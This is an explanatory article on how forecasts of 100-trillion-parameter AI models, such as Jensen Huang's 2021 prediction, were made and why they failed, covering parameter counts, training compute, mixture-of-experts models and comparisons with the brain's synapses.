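# Forecasts of trillion- and hundred-trillion-parameter AI models, and how they fared

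## What a parameter count measures and why people forecast it

A parameter is a number inside a neural network that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the standard measure of a model's size. Between about 2019 and 2022, chip makers, executives and commentators forecast that AI models would soon have as many parameters as the human brain has synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain is usually estimated to have 100 trillion or more synapses.

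In one of the most prominent forecasts, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in an April 2021 keynote that he expected models of more than 100 trillion parameters by 2023, according to Rev's transcript. As of late 2026, nobody has disclosed a language model of that size. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, one of the largest models whose maker has published a parameter count, has 2.4 trillion, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). Whether the forecasters were wrong about AI more broadly or only about parameter counts depends on what a parameter count measures.

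### Parameters and tokens

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A very small network might estimate the price of a flat from its floor area and age. Both inputs go to three middle units. Each unit multiplies the area by one parameter and the age by another, then adds the two products and a third parameter. It passes on the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The final unit multiplies each of the three results by its own parameter, then adds the products and one more parameter to get the estimated price. The middle units have three parameters each and the final unit has four, so the network has 13 parameters.

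The 13 parameters start as random numbers, so the first estimates are useless. During training, a program feeds the network data on flats whose prices are known. After each batch, the program works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would have brought the estimates closer to the real prices, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. Whatever the network captures about prices is stored in those 13 numbers, which engineers also call weights.

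A language model works the same way on text. It takes a sequence of tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and estimates which token comes next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which stack many layers with the same structure. Kaplan and colleagues put a transformer's parameter count at roughly 12 × layers × width², where width is the number of values a layer passes on for each token. The 12 comes from the grids of parameters in each layer. Four grids, each width by width, handle attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens. Two more grids, each four times as large, process the result.

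GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that set the scale for much of the later forecasting, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 173.9 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists 174.6 billion and rounds it to 175 billion. Most of the difference comes from the table that converts tokens into numbers, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count. The later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes. At GPT-3's size, the choice changes the total by less than half a percent, far too little to matter for forecasts that missed by a factor of ten or more.

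### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, also called a sparse model, uses only some of its parameters on each token. Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects one or a few of them for each token. An MoE model's size can therefore be given as its total parameters, which are all those it stores, or its active parameters, which are those it uses on one token.

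A model's total parameter count can be much larger than its active count, the number of parameters it uses on each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. TecAdmin reports that 71 billion of Qwen4-Max's 2.4 trillion parameters, about 3 percent, are active. The model stores almost 14 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer than half as many on each token. A model with over a trillion parameters may therefore need an enormous amount of computation or a fairly moderate amount.

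### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. For a dense model a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, as the flat-price network did, and that makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. Brown and colleagues did the sum for GPT-3, which they trained on 300 billion tokens:

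6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations every second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years, for this computation. Nvidia's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing* gives the same figure as 314 zettaflops, where a zettaflop is 10²¹ operations. The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, which Brown and colleagues put at typically under 10 percent of the total for the models they analysed. For an MoE model, N must count only the active parameters, since the others are not used on a given token.

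Parameter count alone does not determine how much compute training takes. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, had 355 million parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 had 2.65 billion parameters, more than seven times as many, but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues calculated that the two training runs used similar amounts of compute, 4.3 × 10²¹ and 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

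Forecasting a model's training compute from its parameter count requires an assumption about the number of training tokens. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would have about 570 times as many parameters as GPT-3. Training it on the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 would take about 570 times GPT-3's compute. If the number of tokens also grew in proportion to the parameters, training would take more than 300,000 times GPT-3's compute (570 × 570).

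### Why size became the headline figure

Even so, parameter count was a reasonable thing to forecast around 2020, because developers published it and readers could use it to compare two models at a glance. Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's size in the abstract of their paper, noting that it was ten times that of any earlier "non-sparse" language model, and left the compute calculation to an appendix. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, likewise introduced GPT-3 as "the largest known dense language model" and added that its predecessor GPT-2 was over 100 times smaller. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report from the same spring, opened its technical section with the parameter counts of the same two models.

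Chip makers had their own reason to care about parameter counts, because parameters take up memory, which they sell. At two bytes each, GPT-3's parameters fill 350 gigabytes, while the Nvidia processors that Huang showed in 2021 had 80 gigabytes each. He told his audience that the model did not fit in one processor's memory and that customers would have to spread it over several.

People forecast parameter counts mainly because larger models had been more capable. Brown and colleagues listed six steps in the growth of language models, from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and wrote that every step had brought improvements. They then trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with size.

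The LAMBADA test measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. Sceptics had pointed out that doubling model size from one leading model to the next had improved the record by only 1.5 percent, and had concluded that adding more and more hardware and data was the wrong approach. GPT-3 scored 76 percent without worked examples, 8 points above the previous record, and 86 percent with them. Participants in the workshop found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data, and several expected the trend to hold for much larger models.

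Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough training data, each doubling of the parameters cut a model's error by about 5 percent, and that the model's proportions hardly mattered. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the error of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. If shape matters so little, the parameter count alone describes a network rather well. The headline gave only that count, but Kaplan and colleagues held that performance also depended on data and compute, and that all three had to grow together for the best results.

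The GPT-3 experiment could not have shown whether parameter count was the right measure to keep. All eight versions trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute rose almost in proportion to size, and a chart of accuracy against compute would have had nearly the same shape as one against parameters. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of size either, because the training text also grew, from 40 to 570 gigabytes. On the LAMBADA benchmark, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, when given worked examples, beat Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model more than six times its size. This is only weak evidence against ranking models simply by parameters, because Turing-NLG's score came from a different test format.

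By the end of 2021, forecasters had roughly the following record to work from. The first six sizes appear on a chart in Nvidia's slides for Huang's keynote. Google published the Switch Transformer in January 2021, and Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG that October.

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | Allen Institute for AI | 2018 | 94 million | dense |
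| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion | dense |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8.3 billion | dense |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion | dense |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17.2 billion | dense |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | dense |
| Switch Transformer | Google | 2021 | 1.6 trillion | sparse (MoE) |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | 530 billion | dense |

T5 is conventionally classed as dense because it has no router to select among experts. But Brown and colleagues counted only half its parameters as active for any one token, because one half of the model processes the input and the other generates the output.

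Including the Switch Transformer affects the trend more. Dense models grew about 1,900-fold in the roughly 27 months between ELMo and GPT-3, then only threefold in the year and a half to Megatron-Turing NLG. The Switch Transformer, the only model of the eight with more than a trillion parameters, sent each token to a single expert in each MoE layer, so it used a small fraction of its parameters per token. A single trend line through all eight rows combines dense and sparse parameter counts, which measure different things, and is steeper as a result. Huang's forecast did not specify dense or sparse models, but it fails even on the most generous reading, which counts total parameters.

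### Forecasts, capability claims and reported plans

Statements about 100-trillion-parameter models include forecasts, capability claims and reports of a laboratory's plans. A forecast is a prediction that somebody will build a model of a certain size by a certain time, and anyone can check it once that time has passed. A capability claim is that a machine could hold, or could train, a model of that size, which may be true even if no customer ever tries. Reports of a laboratory's plans, often second-hand, can be wrong from the start, or can correctly describe a plan that the laboratory later drops. The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters was a report of this kind.

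The three are easy to confuse because the same people tend to make them on the same occasion. One slide from Huang's keynote describes a product, Nvidia's Megatron software for training transformers, and below that has the words "100 trillion parameters models by 2023". In the speech, Huang also described what a machine could do, estimating that Nvidia's Selene supercomputer would take three to four months to train a model with one trillion parameters. The forecast was for models a hundred times that size, and nothing he said about Selene supports it.

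Capability claims and plans are still easily mistaken for forecasts. Live Science's *Computing architecture could make a million AI chips work as one* reported that in September 2026 the Chinese company Huawei presented a computer architecture called Peerium and said that machines built on it could train models with up to 40 trillion parameters. Besides this capability claim, the article includes a prediction by Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm, that six or seven Chinese laboratories would aim at models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years. Liao was describing the plans of other organisations, which Huawei hopes to supply. Combining the two statements into "40 trillion parameters within two years" would produce a forecast that neither Huawei nor Liao made.

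## The comparison between parameters and the brain's synapses

Forecasters took the target of 100 trillion parameters from neuroscientists' estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain, counting one parameter per synapse. The estimates are rough but good enough for this purpose. The assumption that a parameter is equivalent to a synapse is much weaker, because the two differ in what they store and how often they are active.

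### How researchers count synapses

Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they can be seen only with an electron microscope, and they start to decay shortly after death, according to a study quoted in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Researchers therefore count synapses in small samples of tissue and estimate the total from those counts.

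*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (Tang et al., 2001) estimated the number of synapses in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, for five young men. The team estimated the volume of each of its four main regions and counted synapses in samples from each. They used the disector method, which compares neighbouring thin slices and counts a synapse only if it appears in one slice and not in the next, so a large synapse that runs through many slices is counted once. Multiplying density by volume gave an average of 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of about 28 trillion. Much of that spread came from the sampling rather than from differences between the men. To see whether decay had lowered the count, the team left the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days in conditions like those of a human corpse. Synapse density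 fell by 3.9 percent, which was not statistically significant.

*Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) gives about 150 trillion synapses for the same part of the brain. *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, gives 140 trillion, based on 20 billion neurons with 7,000 connections each. Its figures trace back to Pakkenberg and colleagues, so it is not an independent check.

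Multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron can also give the wrong total. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product because two neurons share each synapse. This would cut 140 trillion to 70 trillion, but it is correct only if the figure per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing connections. Another BioNumbers entry, *Number of synapses in cortex*, gives 360 trillion, based on 29,800 synapses per neuron, but notes that the 29,800 figure does not appear in the source cited for it. Figures for synapse density also vary. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 410 to 490 million synapses per cubic millimetre in parts of the human cortex, while *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million throughout.

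There is less evidence for the number of synapses in the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives an estimate of "probably about 10¹⁴", or 100 trillion, and reports a published range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, given without a citation. Carlsmith uses the same range.

The chip makers Cerebras and Graphcore used a figure of 100 trillion synapses, and Huang gave 125 trillion. Both figures also circulated in popular writing. *Numbers* (Ross, 2011), a magazine list of facts about the nervous system, gives 100 trillion as the minimum for the brain, and *The Human Brain*, a post on an electronics forum, gives 125 trillion for the cortex alone. Both figures look low as totals for the brain, since Tang and colleagues found more synapses in just the neocortex.

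This hardly matters for a forecast. At the rate dense models grew from ELMo to GPT-3, raising the target from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion parameters would delay reaching it by only eight months.

### The case for the comparison

A synapse and a parameter do similar jobs. When an electrical pulse, called a spike, reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, which fires its own spike if the voltage passes a threshold. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that effect in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the activity of the two neurons the synapse connects. The units in the network that priced flats combined their inputs in much the same way.

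Parameters and synapses also both hold what the system has learned. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* states that researchers generally believe the pattern of synaptic strengths encodes long-term information.

Larger models had performed better than smaller ones, and even the low estimate of the brain's synapse count was still hundreds of times GPT-3's parameter count. The brain was also the only known example of general intelligence. Anyone who expected the trend to continue had good reason to think that a network with 100 trillion parameters would be far more capable than GPT-3, but the trend did not support the further claim that it would equal a person.

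Simulated synapses take up memory, as parameters do. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights. His program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step instead.

### What a synapse stores

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used anatomy to estimate how finely a brain can set the strength of a synapse. The team reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, from electron-microscope images. In a few places, the same nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of the receiving neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in size between them should show how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength.

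The differences were small. Across 17 such pairs from three rats, the two volumes typically differed from each other with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. The largest synapses in the sample had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then worked out how many sizes fit into that range if an ideal observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time:

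N = log(60) / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × z) ≈ 26

Here z, about 1.015, sets the spacing for that 69 percent threshold. Since size closely tracks strength, 26 sizes mean 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse (2^4.7 ≈ 26). A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives 23 strengths and 4.5 bits. Bartol and colleagues regard 26 as a minimum, because errors in their reconstruction could make synapses appear less precise than they are. They add that other brain regions need measuring.

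A synapse with 26 levels resembles a coarse parameter, which supports the comparison, but it holds too little information for a one-to-one match. A two-byte parameter takes up 16 bits, so 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each hold as much as 29 trillion such parameters. Other estimates that Carlsmith collected run from 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse, which would put the equivalent between 1.6 trillion and 31 trillion parameters. The lower figure is the size of the Switch Transformer of 2021, which fell far short of human abilities.

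On the other hand, the brain grows new synapses and loses old ones, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts the choice of where a synapse grows as stored information. A synapse that could have formed in any of 1,000 places would carry up to ten bits in its location alone. In a transformer, the designers fix the pattern of connections before training begins.

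Synapses are also less reliable than parameters. A computer reads the same value from a parameter every time, but a synapse releases its chemical signal on only some of the spikes that reach it. Bartol and colleagues calculate that if a synapse responds to one spike in ten, it takes 1,306 spikes, or about 22 minutes at one spike per second, to average out the randomness to the precision they observed.

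### Timing, chemistry and use

A spike's effect at a synapse also changes over several milliseconds, as the channels that let charged particles into the receiving neuron open and close. Signals add up properly only if they arrive close together. Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, allows 40 arithmetic operations per spike for this change over time alone, while the simplest model of a synapse needs a single addition. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a model could summarise the process with little computation or leave it out.

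Neurons also communicate without synapses of this kind. They release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and affect whole groups of cells, and some neurons exchange electrical signals directly. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* notes that synapses can differ in timing and function even on one branch of one neuron. A synapse count leaves all of this out, though how much of it matters for thinking is an open question.

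The brain also uses its connections sparingly. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith estimates that each synapse averages 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, mainly because spikes use so much energy. One study he relies on estimates that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

A dense model with 100 trillion parameters, by contrast, would use them all on every token. It would perform about 200 trillion operations per token, or 2 × 10¹⁵ per second at ten tokens a second. The synapses of a brain with 100 trillion of them would handle a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes per second, and the simplest assumption is that each spike counts as one operation. A model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses could therefore need 20 to 200 times as much arithmetic as the brain. An MoE model is closer to the brain in this respect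 because it leaves most of its parameters idle on each token.

### Why the count gives no date and no level of ability

Carlsmith tried to estimate how many operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does. He wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his results in her forecasts of training compute. His main method was to model the brain's signalling and estimate the operations needed for each part of it. He checked the result against artificial systems that reproduce part of the brain's function, such as vision, and against physical limits on what the brain could compute with the energy it uses. He also briefly considered estimates based on how much information the brain moves around.

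The main method starts from the synapse count:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 operation per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second

After allowing for more complex synapses, the neurons' firing decisions and learning, Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, a 10,000-fold range. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. He described these as rough calculations and said neuroscientists had reached no consensus.

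Hardware within that range already existed in 2020. Carlsmith lists an Nvidia V100 processor, which cost about $10,000, at roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷. He warned against inferring that human-level AI was therefore already possible, because a computer also needs the right software, and training that software takes far more computation than running it. The image-recognition network ResNet-152, for example, used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify an image and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

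The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier expected computing power to match the brain's by 2020 and human-level AI to follow by 2030, according to Dettmers (2015). He allowed the extra time because he thought developers could write the software only once fast enough machines existed. Both dates depended on how quickly computers would improve, which he could not have learned from studying the brain. Likewise, forecasters can derive a date from the brain's 100 trillion synapses only by assuming a growth rate for AI models, which depends on budgets, chips and training data.

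A count of connections also does not show what a system can do. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. As of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that the largest language models had about as many parameters as a cat's brain has synapses. He asked why they were not as smart as a cat, which can plan complex actions and understands the physical world, and concluded that researchers were missing something conceptually important. Language models can also do things a cat cannot, such as write essays, so the comparison also shows that two systems of similar size can have quite different abilities.

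### Hinton's argument from the same numbers

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, used the comparison to argue the opposite. MIT Sloan reported from a conference that May that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. But in an MIT Technology Review interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people.

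He explained part of his reasoning on television that October. According to the transcript in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he said that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in the brain, yet knew far more than any person. This suggested to him that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". The vendors had instead treated the gap in size as a measure of how far AI still had to go.

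The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied with an annotated version of the interview, *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He called it a mistake to compare a chatbot's connections directly with the brain's. The brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, he wrote, and it matters which types a synapse joins, while chatbots have nothing equivalent. He also denied that chatbots "know" things as people do, citing one that had claimed Elon Musk died in a car crash and another that had claimed Marcus kept a pet chicken called Henrietta. His first objection is stronger, and it applies equally to the forecasts of brain-sized models. The second shows that chatbots in 2023 were unreliable, but an unreliable system can still hold more facts than a person.

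The amount of training data also weakens Hinton's argument. Even GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of more than 200 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 5,000 years to read that much. A chatbot may know more than a person simply because it has processed far more text, so its breadth of knowledge is poor evidence of a better learning method.

A speaker on a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, defended the networks by arguing that people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that starts from nothing. If the student and a trained language model are both given a new task, he said, the difference in how much data they need is much smaller. His argument applies to how a model learns after training and leaves open whether the training itself was efficient.

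If Hinton was right, a model with fewer than 100 trillion parameters can hold more knowledge than a person, and if Marcus was right, the number has no particular meaning for AI. Time still treated it as a milestone in a 2023 profile of Hinton, writing that AI systems could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years, or by about 2028, at the rate companies were enlarging their models.

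## Forecasts drawn from the trend in model size

Huang based his dates on the recent growth of language models. In his keynote of 12 April 2021, he said model sizes were "on a pace of doubling every two and half months", according to the captions from NVIDIA (2021). He expected models with several trillion parameters "by next year" and more than 100 trillion by 2023. He mentioned the number of synapses in the brain only afterwards, as "a very loose comparison".

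The accompanying NVIDIA slide plots seven language models by year and size, from ELMo with 94 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Each step up the vertical axis is a factor of ten, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The horizontal axis runs to 2023, but the latest model on the chart dates from May 2020, eleven months before the speech. The chart omits the sparse Switch Transformer, released in January 2021. All seven models are usually classed as dense, so the growth rate Huang quoted describes dense models.

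### Rebuilding the line

Huang did not explain where the two and a half months came from, but the first and last points on the slide reproduce the figure. ELMo appeared in early 2018 and GPT-3 about 27 months later:

log₂(175 billion / 94 million) ≈ 10.9 doublings

27 months / 10.9 doublings ≈ 2.5 months per doubling

Getting from GPT-3 to 100 trillion parameters takes another 9.2 doublings. At one doubling every two and a half months, that is 23 months, which puts a 100-trillion-parameter model around April 2022. Huang's date was therefore later than his own trend implied. If sizes had kept doubling at that pace, the largest model would have had about 1,300 trillion parameters in January 2023 and more than 25,000 trillion in December 2023. Reaching 100 trillion in 2023 required a doubling only every 3.5 to 4.7 months. Either Nvidia allowed for a slowdown, or it got the date from a different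 calculation.

In the same speech, Huang also compared GPT-3 with Google's original transformer, which had 65 million parameters, and said that models had become 3,000 times larger in three years. At this second rate, models would double in size every 3.1 months and reach 100 trillion parameters in the autumn of 2022.

The result also depends heavily on GPT-3, which was ten times the size of Turing-NLG, the record holder three months earlier. A line from ELMo to Turing-NLG has a doubling time of 3.2 months and reaches 100 trillion parameters in mid-2023, which happens to fit Huang's forecast. Adding GPT-3 makes the date more than a year earlier.

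Models had already fallen behind the trend by the day of the speech. At one doubling every two and a half months, the largest dense model should by then have had more than 3 trillion parameters, but the largest that any developer had disclosed was still GPT-3. The Switch Transformer was only about half that size, even counting all the parameters it stores.

### The training time in the same speech

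A minute after the forecast, Huang estimated that training a trillion-parameter model on Selene would take three to four months. Training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on the same machine and data would have taken 300 to 400 months, or 25 to 33 years.

Nvidia's engineers had published the calculation behind such estimates that same month. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, ran training steps of a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 processors and measured the speed. They then estimated how long a full training run would take:

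training time ≈ 8 × T × P / (n × X)

T is the number of training tokens, P the number of parameters, n the number of processors, and X the operations per second that each processor achieves in practice. The factor is 8 rather than the usual 6 because their software saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them. They assumed 450 billion tokens and had measured 163 trillion operations per second on each processor, about half the chip's theoretical maximum. The formula gives 84 days, at the lower end of Huang's range.

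Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on the same 450 billion tokens would have taken 23 years on the original 3,072 processors. To finish in 84 days, a developer would have needed about 307,000 processors running just as efficiently. Huang described Selene as four of Nvidia's SuperPOD systems and gave a top price of $60 million for a new SuperPOD, so a hundred machines like Selene would have cost up to $24 billion at list price. Faster chips would have reduced that cost, but training on more data would have increased it. If the developer had also used a hundred times as many tokens, to keep pace with the parameters, training on the original processors would have taken 2,300 years.

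Sparse models can avoid this obstacle. A mixture-of-experts model that stores 100 trillion parameters but uses only one percent of them on each token needs about as much arithmetic as a dense model with one trillion. Huang may have had such models in mind, but then he should not have used a growth rate taken from a chart of dense models. He told the audience that the long training time meant the world would need "lots of" Nvidia SuperPODs.

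### Growth after GPT-3

In April 2022, Google's PaLM passed Megatron-Turing NLG as the largest dense model, with 540 billion parameters. The largest dense model had grown about threefold in the 23 months since GPT-3, a doubling time of about 14 months. The trend line through ELMo and GPT-3 reaches 100 trillion parameters in April 2022, which is 185 times PaLM's size.

Extending the slower line from GPT-3 through PaLM would put the first 100-trillion-parameter model in 2031. That date is no more reliable than Huang's, because it also rests on two data points.

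The nearer-term half of his forecast was more accurate. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, cite an October 2021 paper on M6-10T, a sparse model from Alibaba with 10 trillion parameters in total. Counting total parameters, multi-trillion-parameter models therefore arrived on time, but no developer had disclosed a dense one by the end of 2022.

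The early slope was steep partly because the line started from ELMo, a small model that was not the largest language system of its day. Villalobos and colleagues list a 2014 version of Word2Vec, a program that turns words into numbers, with around 10 billion parameters. A line from that version to GPT-3 has a doubling time of about a year and a half. They treat Word2Vec as an outlier because it is essentially a large table with an entry for each word and works very differently from later models. Leaving it out is reasonable, but the line then starts when developers had only just begun to enlarge a new kind of network.

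Developers also raised their spending sharply, at a rate they could not sustain. According to *Megatron-LM* (2019), Nvidia used 512 processors for its model with 8.3 billion parameters. Less than a year later, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 for GPT-3, as Narayanan and colleagues report. GPT-3 had about 21 times as many parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 20 times as many processors. A company that has spent little on language models can make such a jump once, but two more would have taken 200,000 processors and then 4 million. The number instead stopped rising for a while. Google trained PaLM on 6,144 processors, though these were newer and faster.

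Part of the jump came from software. A network of more than about 20 billion parameters does not fit in a single server during training, so engineers have to split it across several, and the slow links between servers had made this inefficient. Once engineers solved that problem, they could immediately build models as large as the hardware allowed. After that, growth again depended on how many processors developers were willing to buy and how fast those processors were.

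### What larger datasets showed

Two months after the keynote, Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published a much longer record in Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, covering 139 machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2021. They estimated the growth rates by eye. From 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018, model sizes doubled every 18 to 24 months in every field they looked at. Language models then grew faster, doubling every four to eight months according to two passages in the article and every three to five months according to another.

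Even the fastest of these rates is slower than Huang's. The three researchers also warned that their choice of systems was biased. They tended to include papers that stated a parameter count, particularly those meant to test how large a model could get, and such papers make growth look faster than it was across the field.

The largest system in their collection was a Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters. That was already more than a tenth of Huang's target, but the recommender was not a transformer, and Epoch AI cautions that parameter counts are hardly comparable between different kinds of system.

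In July 2022 Villalobos, Sevilla and four co-authors extended the collection to 238 models and fitted the trends statistically. They included a model if it had more than 1,000 citations, had clear historical importance, set a record on a relevant task, or was used in an important product. They found that model size doubled every 39 months across the 109 models from 1952 to 2018, and every 4.2 months across the 129 models from 2018 to 2022. The 39-month doubling is slower than the earlier estimate, which was made by eye from data starting in 2000.

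Someone who started at GPT-3 and applied the 4.2-month doubling time would have expected 100 trillion parameters in July 2023, so a dataset of 129 models instead of seven would have supported Huang's date. His doubling time was so short because he had too few data points, but the forecast would have failed even with the larger dataset.

The problem was treating all the models as one trend. A single line accounts for only 31 percent of the variation in size after 2018 (on a logarithmic scale). Villalobos and colleagues noticed that many models had fewer than 20 billion parameters and some had more than 70 billion, but hardly any were in between. They call this the parameter gap and credit Derek Jones with spotting it first. Among the 102 models below the gap, sizes doubled every eight months. The 27 models above it showed no growth. The trend line for large language models was flat when sparse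 models were excluded. With them included, it sloped downward, because a few early models, including the Switch Transformer, were sparse and therefore unusually large.

The steep overall trend combined a jump to a higher level with growth among smaller models, while a forecast of the largest model depends on growth at the top. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a small sample by both date and size risks finding patterns that are only noise. To check, they simulated 10,000 datasets in which sizes followed a single trend with random scatter. They estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000, though 10,000 simulations are too few to measure such a small probability precisely. For language models alone the estimate was 2 percent, which is still fairly strong evidence that the gap was real.

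The researchers considered several possible causes of the gap in model sizes just above 20 billion parameters. The cost of splitting a model across servers may have discouraged developers from going only slightly beyond that size, though the practitioners they consulted did not mention it as a major factor. Competition is the best-supported explanation. After GPT-3's tenfold jump in size, a laboratory that wanted to beat it needed either a model at least as large or a new idea. Most of the models above the gap are known for setting records in generating English or Chinese text, while those below it mostly served other purposes. However, Word2Vec had also been ten times larger than its predecessors and no gap followed, which weakens this explanation.

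If competition was the cause, GPT-3 set a new standard size that rivals matched or modestly exceeded. Huang's chart ended at GPT-3, so it could not show whether the next models would keep getting larger or stay close to GPT-3's size.

The forecast dates differ by decades depending on which trend is used. Each date below is extrapolated from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in May 2020, using the doubling time in its row.

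| Source of the growth rate | Models it describes | Doubling time | 100 trillion parameters reached in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's keynote | Dense language models, 2018–2020 | 2.5 months | 2022 |
| Epoch AI | Language models from 2016–2018 onwards | 3 to 8 months | 2022–2026 |
| Epoch AI | All fields, 2000 to 2016–2018 | 18 to 24 months | 2034–2038 |
| Villalobos and colleagues | All fields, 2018–2022 | 4.2 months | 2023 |
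| Villalobos and colleagues | Models below the gap, 2018–2022 | 8 months | 2026 |
| Villalobos and colleagues | Models above the gap, 2018–2022 | no trend | no date |
| Villalobos and colleagues | All fields, 1952–2018 | 39 months | 2050 |
| GPT-3 and PaLM | The largest dense language models | 14 months | 2031 |

### Other forecasts of size

Huang's forecast stands out because it gave both a size and a year. He made it while launching a product and offered no margin of error, but he said "we expect", and nothing in the speech suggests he meant it as anything but a prediction.

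Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues at Microsoft (2019) were more careful. Their paper, *ZeRO*, presented software that spreads the data structures used to train a model over many processors. They wrote that a trillion-parameter model "will inevitably happen", but named no year because they had worked out how long the training would take. BERT-Large, a language model with about 330 million parameters, took 67 minutes to train on 1,024 processors. A trillion-parameter model has about 3,000 times as many parameters, so it would need 140 days on the same hardware and the same data. Since a larger model would probably also need more data, they expected training to take over a year. They concluded that a reasonable training time would require a machine capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second.

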